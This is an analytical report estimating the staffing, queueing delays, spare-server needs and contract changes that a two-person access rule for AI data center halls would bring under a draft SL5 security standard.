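The US government has no wage category for data center technicians, but it has a few similar ones. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), network support specialists averaged $81,870 in May 2025, and electrical and electronic engineering technicians $80,680. Security guards averaged $42,470. CoreWeave offered $65,000 to $85,000, plus a bonus and stock, for a technician in Texas in July 2025. Pay in the hosting industry is harder to interpret because many of its nonsupervisory workers write software. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data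 Processing, Hosting, and Related Services*, nonsupervisory workers in the industry averaged $50.92 an hour in August 2026, and its computer support specialists averaged $71,710 in 2025.

Employers also pay for benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts the cost of a full-time private-sector worker at $54.00 per hour worked, including $36.97 in wages and $4.40 in paid leave. An annual salary already includes paid leave, so the multiplier for a salary is 54.00 ÷ (36.97 + 4.40), or about 1.31. Dividing by wages alone would count leave twice. With benefits, an $81,870 salary costs the employer roughly $107,000.

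The official salary figures leave out extra pay for nights. If half of all hours earn a 10 percent premium, the extra pay comes to about $4,000. Adding this slightly overstates the total because the benefits figure already includes an average amount of premium pay.

Vetting is the least certain item. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard gives no price for its interviews, monitoring and rescreening, and no operator is known to have published one. An allowance of $9,000 per person per year brings the total to a round $120,000. If vetting actually cost $30,000, the total would rise by less than a fifth. Using the hosting industry's $50.92 an hour instead gives about $153,000 per employee, which may be more realistic for people who have to accept intensive monitoring and restrictions on their next job.

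| Arrangement at the illustrative site | Posts | Employees | Annual cost at $120,000 each | Annual cost at $153,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extra post shared by four halls | 1 | 4.9 | $0.6 million | $0.7 million |
| One extra post per hall | 4 | 19.5 | $2.3 million | $3.0 million |
| Two people continuously in every hall, total | 8 | 38.9 | $4.7 million | $6.0 million |

These costs cover the people in the posts but not recruiters, extra supervisors, or the vetting of existing staff. At $9,000 each, the allowance for ten existing custodians comes to $90,000 a year.

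If the second person is a guard, the same steps applied to a salary of $42,470 give about $67,000 a year, a little over half the cost of a technician. A guard can notice someone pocketing a drive. But if the rule requires the second person to witness the work and understand it, a guard who can't tell a routine reseat from tampering adds little. Someone on a guard's salary also probably wouldn't agree to top-tier vetting and post-employment restrictions without a large raise. Demand for guards is rising too. An executive at Salute, which provides staff to data centers, described "an incredible uptick" in inquiries about security services in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026).

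### Finding and keeping custodians

The owner of 100,000 accelerators can probably afford a few million dollars a year, but vetted technicians are hard to hire quickly. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 53 percent of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46 percent a year earlier. The most common shortages were of junior and mid-level operations staff and of electrical staff, each reported by 38 percent of operators. New construction competes for many of the same people. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reports that about a quarter of the year's data center job postings were for installation and maintenance workers.

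Keeping people is also difficult. In the Uptime Institute's *Data Center Staffing and Hiring Survey Findings* (2025), 64 percent of owners and operators had lost at least one employee in the past year, and 57 percent named junior and mid-level operations among the roles with the highest turnover. More than half had raised salary spending. The problem is worst at colocation companies, which rent space to other firms' equipment. About half of the employees who left these companies had stayed two years or less, according to the Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025). At companies running their own data centers, nearly three-quarters of those who left had stayed at least three years, so a laboratory that runs its own may get more use out of each investigation it pays for.

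Vetting requirements shrink the pool of eligible applicants. CoreWeave already requires US citizenship for the Texas job, even without a two-person rule. A custodian must also pass the vetting, which takes an unknown amount of time. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access during vetting, with compensating controls. If one of those controls is an escort, a new hire will take up a custodian's time for months before being able to work as one. Vetting alone could easily take most of the six months targeted for activating SL5.

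The 13-month rescreening is a fairly small burden. A group of 24 custodians would need about 22 rescreenings a year, or roughly two a month, and a group of 39 would need three a month. But if a site activates the standard with everyone newly vetted, all of the rescreenings fall due together 13 months later, and a backlog could take several people off the roster at once. Staggering the rescreenings from the start avoids this. Suspensions can't be scheduled, because the draft standard provides for suspending access when monitoring turns up a sign of risk, which takes the custodian off the roster that night.

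### Nights, fatigue and absences

The Uptime Institute found shifts of more than ten hours at 17 percent of data centers in 2023, and at 16 to 20 percent in later surveys. The 12-hour shifts at Fluidstack and xAI are longer than those at most data centers. Longer shifts mean fewer handovers and more days off, but staff also spend more time in the hall at the end of a long night. ITPro's *Data center staff are getting burnt out* cites an Uptime Institute estimate that human error contributed, directly or indirectly, to between two-thirds and four-fifths of all incidents. It also reports the institute's view that fatigue from long shifts is an underrated cause.

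A second person may catch a tired colleague's mistake, though no data center is known to have measured this. The rule could also make people more tired. The Uptime Institute's *Operators struggle to retain staff and fill vacant positions* (2024) reports that nearly a third of operators frequently extended shifts by two hours or more. When a repair runs past the end of a 12-hour shift, someone working alone can stay to finish it, but a pair must both stay unless the site brings in a rested replacement with the right authorization. Watching another person work at five in the morning is also dull, and a half-asleep witness can comply with the rule without reliably checking the work.

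Hiring to the relief factor gives the site enough employees over a year, but it doesn't guarantee that both members of a pair turn up for a particular shift. Soon puts average sickness absence in the United States at 2.9 days a year, or about 1.2 percent of working days. With exactly two custodians on each 12-hour shift, at least one would be missing on about 17 of the year's 730 shifts, and the other couldn't enter any hall until a replacement arrived. With three custodians on each shift, fewer than two would be present on only about one shift every three years, assuming that absences are independent. They won't be entirely independent, because people who work whole shifts together tend to catch the same illnesses.

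A shift supervisor or facilities operator already on shift could serve as the third custodian after vetting, for little more than the $9,000 allowance per person. If nobody on shift is suitable, the backup role requires another round-the-clock post, which means finding and vetting another 5 employees.

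## How much would pairing slow repairs, and what does the lost computing cost?

Even with a full roster, a two-person access rule slows repairs. Four technicians who could work on four servers at once can work on only two, so more faults have to wait. The cost of waiting depends on what else stops. If a spare has replaced the broken server, a two-hour delay costs the illustrative site less than $200. If the whole training job is waiting for the repair, the same delay costs at least half a million dollars.

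### The steps of a paired repair

Suppose a server has failed its remote tests and needs a new network card. The table shows the repair from the ticket to the log entry. The times are assumed for the illustrative site, not measured.

| Step | Alone (minutes) | As a pair (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket and confirm that the server is out of use | 5 | 5 |
| Find and brief a second custodian who is free | 0 | 5 |
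| Collect the part and tools | 10 | 10 |
| Pass the entry vestibule | 2 | 4 |
| Replace the part | 45 | 45 |
| Run the first tests | 20 | 20 |
| Leave through the vestibule, with a check of what comes out | 3 | 6 |
| Log the visit | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | **90** | **105** |

The rule adds a total of 15 minutes across four of the eight steps. Logging takes longer because two people have to confirm what happened. Entry takes longer because both have to identify themselves in the vestibule, a small room between two doors that can't both be open. The vestibule can also conflict with the rule. Many vestibules admit one person at a time so that nobody can slip in behind an authorized colleague, which leaves the first person alone in the hall until the second arrives. The operator needs either a vestibule that can check two people together or an assessor who accepts one person being alone for a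 minute.

Mistakes also waste more time with a pair. Besides the walk, going back for a forgotten part takes a lone technician 5 minutes in the vestibule and a pair 10, because they have to go together. Long tests matter less, because the pair can leave the hall empty while the tests run.

The best measurements of delay at night cover restarting jobs rather than handling hardware. On its 504-GPU cluster, Lablup found a median downtime of 1.9 hours in the four cases where software restarted training, and 3.3 hours in the 17 cases where staff did. The slowest manual recovery took 53 hours. Lablup attributes the long delays to faults at night and on weekends, when nobody could respond immediately. Most of the manual recoveries probably needed only one person, who didn't have to enter the room. Recovery could take longer at a site that has to reach two people, unless both are already on shift.

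Getting a server back into service can also take longer than repairing it. After one hardware replacement on the same cluster, nobody renewed the GPU software licenses, so the repaired machines couldn't rejoin the pool. The training job couldn't get the 60 servers it needed, and its automatic restarts failed for hours. A second custodian in the hall wouldn't have shortened that delay. Lablup later switched to licenses that can move between machines.

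### Four people, two pairs

Pairing cuts the number of repairs four technicians can do at once from four to two, which is a bigger problem than the 15 extra minutes. To isolate this effect, we assume for now that a repair takes 1.5 hours whether one or two people are present. The site has 20 repairs a day, close to its high rate of 21, and four technicians on every shift. We leave out inspections and cleaning because they can wait until someone is free.

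Twenty 1.5-hour repairs a day take 30 hours, so an average of 30 ÷ 24 = 1.25 repairs are in progress at any time. Two pairs can handle that average load, but faults arrive at random, so a third server sometimes fails while both pairs are busy.

The Erlang C formula, which the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges, gives the chance of this. It assumes that faults arrive independently at a steady average rate and that repair lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few very long ones. If *a* is the average number of repairs in progress and *c* is the number that the staff can do at once, the chance that a new fault has to wait is

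$$P = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\dfrac{a^k}{k!}+\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}$$

With a mean repair length *s*, the mean wait across all faults, including those that don't wait at all, is

$$W = \frac{P \cdot s}{c-a}$$

For two pairs, *a* is 1.25 and *c* is 2. The top of the fraction is 0.781 × 2.667 = 2.083, and the bottom is 1 + 1.25 + 2.083 = 4.333, so P is 0.48. The mean wait is 0.48 × 1.5 ÷ 0.75 = 0.96 hours, or 58 minutes.

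| Staff on shift | Repairs at once | Share of time busy | Faults that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people working alone | 4 | 31% | 4% | 1 minute |
| Four people as two pairs | 2 | 63% | 48% | 58 minutes |
| Six people as three pairs | 3 | 42% | 16% | 8 minutes |
| Eight people as four pairs | 4 | 31% | 4% | 1 minute |

Having the same four people work in two pairs raises the mean wait from about 1 minute to 58 minutes. Just over half of the faults get a pair immediately, and the rest wait two hours on average. Adding a third pair removes most of the delay, because all three are rarely busy at once.

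A single pair can't keep up, since it has only 24 hours a day for 30 hours of work. If the site runs one pair on a 12-hour night shift, the pair can repair eight of the about ten servers that fail overnight, leaving at least two for the morning. At the site's low rate of 8 repairs a day, a single pair could keep up, with a mean wait of 90 minutes. Two pairs would cut that wait to 6 minutes.

Return visits could overload two pairs as well. If every fault at the high rate needs a second visit of the same length, the site has 63 hours of paired work a day. A fault would then wait about three hours for each visit with three pairs, and about 24 minutes with four.

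Assuming exponentially distributed repair times probably overstates the wait for routine work. If every repair took exactly 1.5 hours, the mean wait for two pairs would be roughly half as long. But at a real site, an occasional repair takes all afternoon, and a batch of faults with a shared cause would break the assumption of independent arrivals and lengthen the queue.

### Does the second person do any useful work?

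The figures so far are for a second person who only watches. If the pair works faster than one technician, both the job and the queue are shorter. The next table shows the effect for two pairs. For comparison, four technicians working separately finish a repair an average of 91 minutes after the ticket is opened.

| Effect of pairing on the length of a job | Job length | Mean wait | Ticket to finish |
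|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes longer | 105 minutes | 119 minutes | 224 minutes |
| No effect | 90 minutes | 58 minutes | 148 minutes |
| 20 percent shorter | 72 minutes | 24 minutes | 96 minutes |
| 30 percent shorter | 63 minutes | 15 minutes | 78 minutes |

The result is very sensitive to this assumption. If a second person shortens the job by a bit more than a fifth, two pairs finish repairs as quickly as four people working alone. But if the second person doesn't help and the extra steps at the door and in the log add 15 minutes, the mean wait doubles to about two hours.

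A saving of a fifth seems plausible for heavy or awkward jobs, such as pulling out a server and handling its cables, but many of those already take two people without the rule. It seems unlikely for replacing an optical module. The saving also depends on what the assessor expects of the second person. Someone who has to witness every action might be able to hold a cable but can't prepare the next job at another rack.

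The looser reading, which lets the pair repair different servers in the same hall, saves a lot of labor only if the operator lets repairs accumulate and does several in one visit. At 20 repairs a day across the four halls, each hall has an average of 0.31 repairs in progress, so two are under way in the same hall only about 4 percent of the time.

### From waiting time to idle servers

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, converts these delays into lost machines. The average number of machines out of service equals the rate at which they go out of service multiplied by the average time each one stays out. This holds for any distribution of repair lengths, so it doesn't depend on Erlang's assumptions.

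If pairing delays 20 repairs a day by 2 hours each, an average of 20 × 2 ÷ 24 = 1.67 more servers are out of service, or about 0.013 percent of the site's 12,500. In the basic example, the delay is 56 minutes longer than with four people working alone, which keeps an average of 0.8 of a server idle. Pairing would make the repair queue much worse but would probably not noticeably change the site's total output.

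With the 2-hour delay, the site loses 20 × 2 × 8 × 365 = 116,800 GPU-hours a year, out of a total of 876 million. A GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for an hour.

### What is a GPU-hour worth?

Rental prices are the easiest way to value lost computing. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the H100 rented for $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October in actual transactions with specialized AI cloud companies. The median advertised price was $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives "implied" prices for November 28 of $9.52 for the newer B200 and $10.85 for the B300. Implied prices are weaker evidence than records of transactions. The calculations below use $2.74 and $9.52 as low and high prices.

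The high price may well exceed what a large customer pays, because customers don't rent 100,000 GPUs by the hour. Between May and November 2026, 24-month contract prices for B200s also rose less than spot prices, by 14 percent compared with 28 percent, according to figures from the price tracker Silicon Data in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news brief.

In late November, SpaceX reportedly cut rents by up to about 35 percent for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200. The source is 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper article about a client note from the research firm SemiAnalysis. A budget based on a single week's price could easily be wrong by a third.

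Rent also only approximates what the operator loses when a GPU sits idle. A laboratory that sells access to its models earns money from tokens, the units of text that models process. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose, so such a laboratory may lose less revenue per idle GPU than the rent suggests. A laboratory trying to finish a training run before a competitor might value an hour of GPU time at much more than the rent.

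At these prices, delaying every repair by 2 hours costs between $320,000 and $1.1 million a year. The 56-minute delay costs a little under half as much.

### When one fault stops the whole job

These figures assume that only the broken server is idle. Large training jobs synchronize their servers at every step, so a job that is missing one server and has no replacement may stop. If a job on all 100,000 GPUs stops for 2 hours, the site loses 200,000 GPU-hours, which is more than it would lose in a year if every ordinary repair were delayed by 2 hours.

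| What waits during a 2-hour delay | GPUs idle | GPU-hours lost | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $9.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The broken server, with a spare in its place | 8 | 16 | $44 | $152 |
| A group of 125 servers that the job can do without | 1,000 | 2,000 | $5,500 | $19,000 |
| The whole job | 100,000 | 200,000 | $548,000 | $1.9 million |

The middle row applies when the software can drop a group of servers and continue with the others. Not every job is set up for this. Lablup's job required exactly 60 servers and couldn't start with 59.

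Clusters that serve finished models can often avoid the worst row. On a Huawei system running a model across 80 accelerators, Li and colleagues cut recovery from a failed chip from 83.1 seconds to 10.2 by rearranging the work over the remaining chips instead of restarting everything. Their design works even if the failed chip never comes back, so service doesn't have to wait for a technician. It uses copies of the lost weights on other chips, reloads the weights from disk, or accepts a small loss of accuracy. It covers isolated single-chip failures, but not the loss of several servers or a network break.

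Checkpoints, the saved copies from which a training job restarts, limit a separate loss: the work done since the last save. On Lablup's cluster, 23 abnormal terminations destroyed an average of 0.98 hours of work each, and loading the checkpoint and data took another 33 minutes on average. The two-person rule affects neither figure when a spare is available, because the restart doesn't need anyone in the hall.

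More frequent checkpoints reduce the lost work but take up time themselves. The standard compromise, the Young/Daly formula, is

$$T = \sqrt{2\delta M}$$

where *T* is the best interval between checkpoints, *δ* is the time that one takes to save, and *M* is the average time between failures. With 18 seconds to save and 56.2 hours between failures, Lablup calculated an interval of 45 minutes. Its main training phase actually used about 134 minutes. By Lablup's estimate, saving checkpoints and repeating lost work cost 2.2 percent of training time in that phase.

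A single job running across the illustrative site might be interrupted every 30 minutes. If saving still took 18 seconds, the formula would give a checkpoint interval of about four minutes. Checkpointing that often would keep the lost work small, but a job with no server to restart on would still lose all the time it spent waiting.

### How many spares are enough?

Whether a delay costs $44 or $548,000 therefore depends mostly on the spare pool. Little's law gives the pool's minimum size. If repairs take 24 hours on average, including the wait for parts and a long final test, a site with 20 repairs a day has an average of 20 servers out of service and needs at least 20 spares.

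The pool has to be larger than that because the number of servers out at once varies. If faults are independent, that number follows a Poisson distribution, and 35 spares are enough 99.9 percent of the time. Adding 2 hours to each repair raises the average to 21.7 servers, and the same protection takes 37 spares. If network layout or security prevents the halls from sharing spares, each hall needs 13, or 52 in total, and the 2-hour delay raises the total to 56.

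Even a small average delay can be expensive if a site with a tight pool doesn't add those few extra spares. If the operator introduces the rule but keeps 35 spares, the time spent with too few servers rises from about 7 hours a year to 26. The extra 19 hours cost between $5 million and $18 million at the two rental prices if the whole job stops whenever it is one server short. Two more spares cost between $380,000 and $1.3 million a year in rent and remove nearly all of that loss.

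Most operators probably keep a larger share of spares than 35 for 12,500 servers. IBM keeps about 10 percent of its servers spare, which would be 1,250 at the illustrative site, and Lablup's cluster had 3 spares for 60 training servers. Operators need the margin because vendor repairs can take much longer than a day and one power fault can take out many servers together. If a site sized its spare pool for those events, 2 more hours per repair would make little difference.

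But spares only help if they are available. Lablup's three were often busy, because operators ran small jobs on suspect machines to keep them out of the main training run. With so few healthy machines left over, nearly the same 60 servers ran every large job. Lablup suggests a larger pool, or letting the main job evict smaller ones automatically. Eviction is also attractive at the illustrative site, because spares could do low-priority work until they were needed for the main job, which would recover part of their cost.

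### More spares or more pairs?

An operator with two pairs on every shift could hire a third pair instead of buying spare servers. Filling two more posts around the clock takes about 9.7 employees, who would cost $1.17 million a year at $120,000 each. The third pair cuts the mean wait from 58 minutes to 8, which keeps an average of 0.7 more servers in use. One additional spare would more than replace that capacity, at a rental cost of $190,000 to $670,000 a year.

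| Option | Annual cost | Average servers gained |
|---|---|---|
| One more spare | $190,000 to $670,000 | 1 |
| A third pair on every shift, 1.5-hour repairs | $1.17 million | 0.7 |
| A third pair on every shift, 1.75-hour repairs | $1.17 million | 1.4 |

For ordinary repairs, the third pair would pay for itself only if a GPU-hour were worth more than about $24. If each paired repair takes 15 minutes longer, the third pair saves more waiting time and the threshold falls to about $11.50, slightly above the implied hourly price of a B300. Spares are still cheaper in that case, though by a smaller margin at the high price.

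A spare server doesn't help when a network switch shared by many servers fails, or when a leak forces the operator to shut down a row. For these faults, the time until a pair reaches the hall can matter as much as the repair itself. The third pair would cover its cost if it prevented 4.3 hours of whole-site stoppage a year at the low GPU price, or 1.2 hours at the high one.

Better dispatching achieves much of this without hiring anyone. With two pairs on shift, a job-stopping fault that joins the back of the queue waits 58 minutes on average. Moving it to the front cuts the average to 22 minutes, because both pairs are busy only 48 percent of the time, and one then becomes free in about 45 minutes. The best option is for a pair to leave an ordinary repair and go straight to the urgent one. This keeps the ordinary server's 8 GPUs idle for another hour or two, which costs $150 or less, while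 each minute saved on the urgent fault is worth at least $4,500.

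## How would the rule change vendor visits and remote-hands contracts?

The calculations so far assume that one operator employs everyone who enters the illustrative site's halls. Many AI laboratories rent at least some of their computing, so people from several companies may handle the equipment. Those companies' contracts then have to require two-person access.

### Who touches the hardware

A laboratory that rents data center space brings its own servers, and the landlord supplies power, cooling and a locked room. The laboratory can send in its own technicians or buy remote hands, a paid service in which the data center's technicians do physical work on a customer's equipment. If the laboratory instead rents computing from a cloud provider, the provider's staff repair the provider's servers, and the laboratory may have no right to enter the hall.

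Other companies send workers into the building under both arrangements. The server maker may send a field engineer for warranty repairs, as it usually did when GPU boards failed on IBM's cluster. Specialist contractors service the chillers, pumps, batteries and switchgear. According to Uptime Institute's *Technologies and strategies to reduce risk* (2023), customers, vendors and facility staff all need access to even the most sensitive equipment rooms, and operators find it particularly hard to deal with misbehavior by these trusted people. The landlord's staff may also work for a contractor. Salute, a staffing company, serves 80 percent of data center operators worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government.

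Anthropic uses several of these arrangements at once. It has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity in two data center clusters, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter post by capefearadvisors based on company filings. The post also describes a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes large commitments to cloud companies. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centers. Anthropic might therefore have to apply the two-person rule as a tenant, a cloud customer and an owner.

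The SpaceX agreement costs $1.25 billion a month, so spending a few million dollars a year on the second person the rule requires would hardly affect the price. A bigger obstacle is that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, which gives a provider little reason to put its technicians through months of vetting.

### What remote hands cost

Under a remote-hands contract, the customer opens a ticket, a technician does the job, and the data center operator bills by the hour with a minimum charge. EdgeConneX's *Remote Hands Solution Brief* (2023) lists one price for simple tasks and another for technical work. Flexential's *Remote Hands service* lists a single rate of $220 an hour, up from $200 in the company's *Remote Hands* (2022). Tier.Net's *Remote Hands Rates* lists rates that vary by site, and 365 Data Centers' *Remote Hands Policy* (2024) sets a two-hour minimum for each after-hours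 incident.

| Service | Price per hour | Minimum or billing unit | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeConneX, escorts and simple tasks | $150 in business hours, $250 otherwise | 1 hour | 4 hours, in business hours only |
| EdgeConneX, technical work | $250, plus $150 per dispatch | 1 hour | 2 hours, at any time |
| Flexential | $220 | 1 hour | Depends on priority and available staff |
| Tier.Net, Ashburn, Virginia | $125 in business hours, $250 otherwise | 15 minutes, or 1 hour after hours | Not listed |
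| 365 Data Centers, after hours | Not listed | 2 hours | Best efforts within 3 hours |

EdgeConneX's business hours are 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, so 123 of the week's 168 hours count as after hours. If faults arrive evenly through the week, 73 percent of them occur after hours, and an escort costs an average of $223 an hour.

A laboratory renting whole halls would probably pay less than these list prices. QTS's *Remote Hands Schedules* refers customers to a sales representative for rates, and Equinix's *Pricing and Invoices* offers 5 to 40 percent off hours bought in advance. Public-sector prices are also somewhat lower. A price list published by the City of Santa Ana shows remote hands from the cloud company Virtustream at $150 an hour, or $139.50 under the contract. Stanford University IT charges $168 an hour for data center labor. Smartnet's federal contract price for installation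 technicians is $72.59, which doesn't include keeping someone on call overnight.

Equinix has the clearest terms for a second technician. It assigns one technician by default, adds others when the work or the site requires them, and bills the time each records. A paired repair therefore costs twice as much as a solo repair of the same length. Equinix also bills each cage (a customer's fenced-off area) separately, with a 30-minute minimum. If it treated the illustrative site's four halls as four cages and applied the minimum to each technician, it would bill four hours for a pair that did one ten-minute job in each hall, which is 80 minutes of labor.

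Some remote-hands contracts charge a fixed monthly fee instead of an hourly rate. H5 Data Centers' *Data Center Solutions Remote Hands* includes one such plan, called "All-You-Can-Eat." If a customer on that plan adopted the two-person rule, the landlord would pay for the extra labor until it could raise the fee or exclude two-person work.

### A four-hour visit

Data center landlords already sell escort services. QTS's *Remote Hands* (2024) lists escorts as a standard service, and QTS's *Data Center Rules and Regulations* distinguishes a "drop" escort, who takes a customer's contractor to the customer's space, from a "stay" escort, who remains there. QTS charges its remote-hands rate for both.

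Under the SL5 draft, that stay escort would often need an escort too, because ordinary QTS employees lack top-tier vetting. A laboratory could hire escorts from its landlord only if the landlord employed custodians. Otherwise, it would have to keep its own custodians on site, including at night, to accompany the technicians it hires from the landlord.

Suppose a server maker's engineer comes at night for four hours of work, and one or two custodians must accompany the engineer, depending on how the draft is read. Each custodian also spends half an hour on entry, exit and the activity log, and loses an hour because the engineer arrives late. The table uses EdgeConneX's prices for ordinary escorts, and a landlord would presumably charge more for custodians. The last row uses the laboratory's own custodians at $120,000 ÷ 1,800 hours, or about $67 an hour.

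| Escort cost of the visit | One custodian | Two custodians |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours of work, at $250 an hour | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Entry, exit and logging | $125 | $250 |
| Waiting for the engineer | $250 | $500 |
| **Total at night** | **$1,375** | **$2,750** |
| Same visit on a weekday, at $150 an hour | $825 | $1,650 |
| Same visit with the laboratory's own custodians | $367 | $733 |

The engineer's time costs the same under either reading. Uberduck, a small hosting provider in the San Francisco Bay Area, says a technician's round trip typically takes two hours, and it bills for that time on urgent visits. An engineer at $250 an hour would cost $1,625 for that travel and four and a half hours on site, unless the warranty covers it. Including the engineer, the night visit costs $3,000 with one custodian and $4,375 with two. Under the one-custodian reading, little would change for a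 site that already pays for a stay escort, apart from the cost of vetting the escort.

Two such visits every weekday, or 520 a year, would take 2,860 hours of custodian time under the one-custodian reading and 5,720 under the other. That is the work of 1.6 or 3.2 employees and would cost about $190,000 or $380,000 a year.

A canceled visit wastes less labor but can cause a long delay. Suppose the engineer travels for two hours and waits for one, but a custodian never arrives. The engineer's wasted time costs $750. Under the two-custodian reading, the other custodian may have come, costing another $250. The customer then has to rebook, and Flexential asks for two weeks' notice for any job longer than an hour. Even with a spare in its place, an eight-GPU server broken for two more weeks loses 2,688 GPU-hours, worth between $7,400 and $26,000 at the rental prices used earlier. The booking terms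 can therefore affect the cost of a canceled visit much more than the escort's hourly rate does.

### New Zealand's repair rule and the size of the crew

New Zealand's government already has a similar rule for vendor visits. GCSB's *Product Maintenance and Repairs* (2025), a section of its security manual, recommends that a cleared technician repair equipment containing storage media on site. An agency may use an uncleared technician if a cleared and briefed person escorts them. The escort must have the authority to direct the technician, and should know the product well enough to understand the work.

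The rule requires only one escort, but not everyone would qualify. EdgeConneX puts "facility escort" in the same price category as trash removal. An escort who understands GPU servers would more plausibly be billed at its technical rate, which would raise the price of a weekday visit with one escort from $825 to $1,525, including the dispatch fee. A laboratory's own hardware technicians would meet GCSB's standard more easily than most guards would, but the laboratory also needs them for other repairs.

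GCSB also recommends wiping equipment before an uncleared technician works on it. Wiping helps less in an AI data hall, because the other 3,124 servers may still hold weights. The technician still needs an escort unless someone takes the server out of the hall first. GCSB recommends a technical inspection when equipment returns from off-site repair, so taking the server out replaces some escort time with inspection time.

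For larger crews, GCSB says only that there should be enough escorts to oversee all activities. The US Department of Energy (2024) generally allows up to five visitors per escort at its headquarters buildings, and up to three per cleared escort in security areas. The SL5 draft sets no escort-to-visitor ratio.

A ratio of one escort to three contractors would make the choice between the two readings matter less. Six contractors replacing coolant pipes would need two escorts, which also satisfies the two-custodian reading. Two of the laboratory's own custodians would cost about $1,070 for an eight-hour day. If an assessor wanted one custodian per contractor, the six would cost $3,200, and few sites could spare that many at once. The two-custodian reading adds people only for crews of three or fewer, which probably includes most visits by field engineers.

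### Clauses that would have to change

**Response guarantees.** A promise to respond may cover only a reply to the ticket. Iron Mountain's *Smart Hands spec sheet* (2019) guarantees an acknowledgement within 30 minutes, or the service is free. Under the two-person rule, customers need a guarantee that everyone required will be at the hall door by a certain time. Under EdgeConneX's published terms, if a customer opens a ticket at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a technician should respond by 8 p.m., but the customer isn't guaranteed an escort until noon on Monday, 64 hours after that deadline. Flexential classes vendor escorts as low priority and acknowledges those requests by the next business day. An expedite fee doesn't necessarily help, since Equinix's *Smart Hands FAQs* allow the company to propose another time when staff are short.

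Ordinary contracts specify a type of worker, but a contract for custodians would have to list vetted individuals by name. Iron Mountain's federal price list describes its "Helping Hands" staff by education and experience, which ranges from zero to four years. Under Centersquare's *Data Center Work Rules*, contractors who complete an orientation and pass a written exam receive a one-year certificate that is valid at all of the company's data centers. A custodian contract would also need to set a minimum number of custodians for every shift and limit the landlord's freedom to move them to other customers. The landlord's employees would have to accept the laboratory's monitoring and its restrictions on later jobs. Replacements would need building access as well as vetting. QTS requires 48 hours' notice for a badge, so a custodian called in at midnight would need to have one already.

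**Liability when no escort is available.** Digital Realty's *Colocation Service Availability Metric* lets a customer leave without penalty after more than eight consecutive hours of facility downtime, unless the outage is "excused". If the landlord's engineer can't reach a failing cooling unit because the laboratory's custodian is absent, the landlord will surely call the outage excused. If the landlord was supposed to supply the custodian, the laboratory will want compensation, but the usual credits are small. Digital Realty's credit for humidity outside the agreed range is two days of the space fee, regardless of the value of the idle GPUs.

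Insurance wouldn't cover the difference. QTS requires contractors to carry at least $1 million of general liability cover per occurrence. Losses from a stoppage of the whole illustrative site would exceed that minimum in about 3.6 hours at the low GPU price and in just over an hour at the high one, and the policy probably wouldn't pay for lost computing anyway.

A server maker whose warranty promises an engineer within four hours will want arrival at the gate to count as meeting that deadline. The contract should specify who pays for a second trip, and whether the laboratory's custodians may replace parts themselves without losing the warranty. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would also slow field engineers down, because it allows no external network connections or wireless devices in the protected area. The maker can't diagnose a server remotely, and its engineer can't phone a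 colleague from beside the rack. If the engineer and a single custodian leave the hall to make a call, just passing through the vestibule both ways takes about ten minutes.

**Subcontractors.** The company that signs the contract may not employ the technician who does the work. HPE's *Service Description* offers remote hands at data centers run by another company, the colocator, which may change the hourly rate during the agreement. Thiergart and colleagues want main contractors to pass security requirements down to relevant subcontractors, and want checks on suppliers up to five companies away. For repairs, that means the vetting terms must also cover anyone who fills in for the cooling company on a weekend.

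As a landlord, QTS reserves the right to inspect customers' space for compliance with its safety rules. Under the two-person rule, a laboratory couldn't let an inspector in alone, so the lease would have to require an escort for inspections and limit how long the landlord has to wait for one.

### Vet, employ or take the building

Vetting a vendor's engineer reduces the number of people needed for a visit only under the two-custodian reading. The number falls from three to two, which saves $367 a visit if the laboratory uses its own custodians. Under the one-custodian reading, the number stays the same because a vetted engineer still needs a second person. With an assumed vetting allowance of $9,000 a year per engineer, each engineer would have to visit about 25 times a year to justify the expense. At 520 visits a year, vetting ten regular engineers would cost $90,000 and save about $190,000.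 If the vendor drew on 30 engineers, vetting them all would cost more than it saved.

The landlord's technicians are better candidates because they are at the site every day, but colocation companies have high turnover. Vetting also may not transfer between customers. The SL5 draft has each organization assign its own sensitivity levels, so an engineer who serves three laboratories might be vetted three times.

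A laboratory could also hire a company that supplies only escorts. BGI's *Security Escort Services, Los Alamos National Laboratory* advertises government-cleared escorts who accompany uncleared vendors at the nuclear weapons laboratory. That business can recruit people who hold a government clearance, but SL5 custodians don't yet have a comparable recognized qualification.

Once there is regular work, employing the second person directly costs less than paying for one by the hour. Staffing one post around the clock costs about $584,000 a year at $120,000 per employee. At Flexential's rate of $220 an hour, that amount would pay for 7.3 hours of remote hands a day, or 12.1 hours with a 40 percent discount, but the illustrative site needs at least 16 hours a day.

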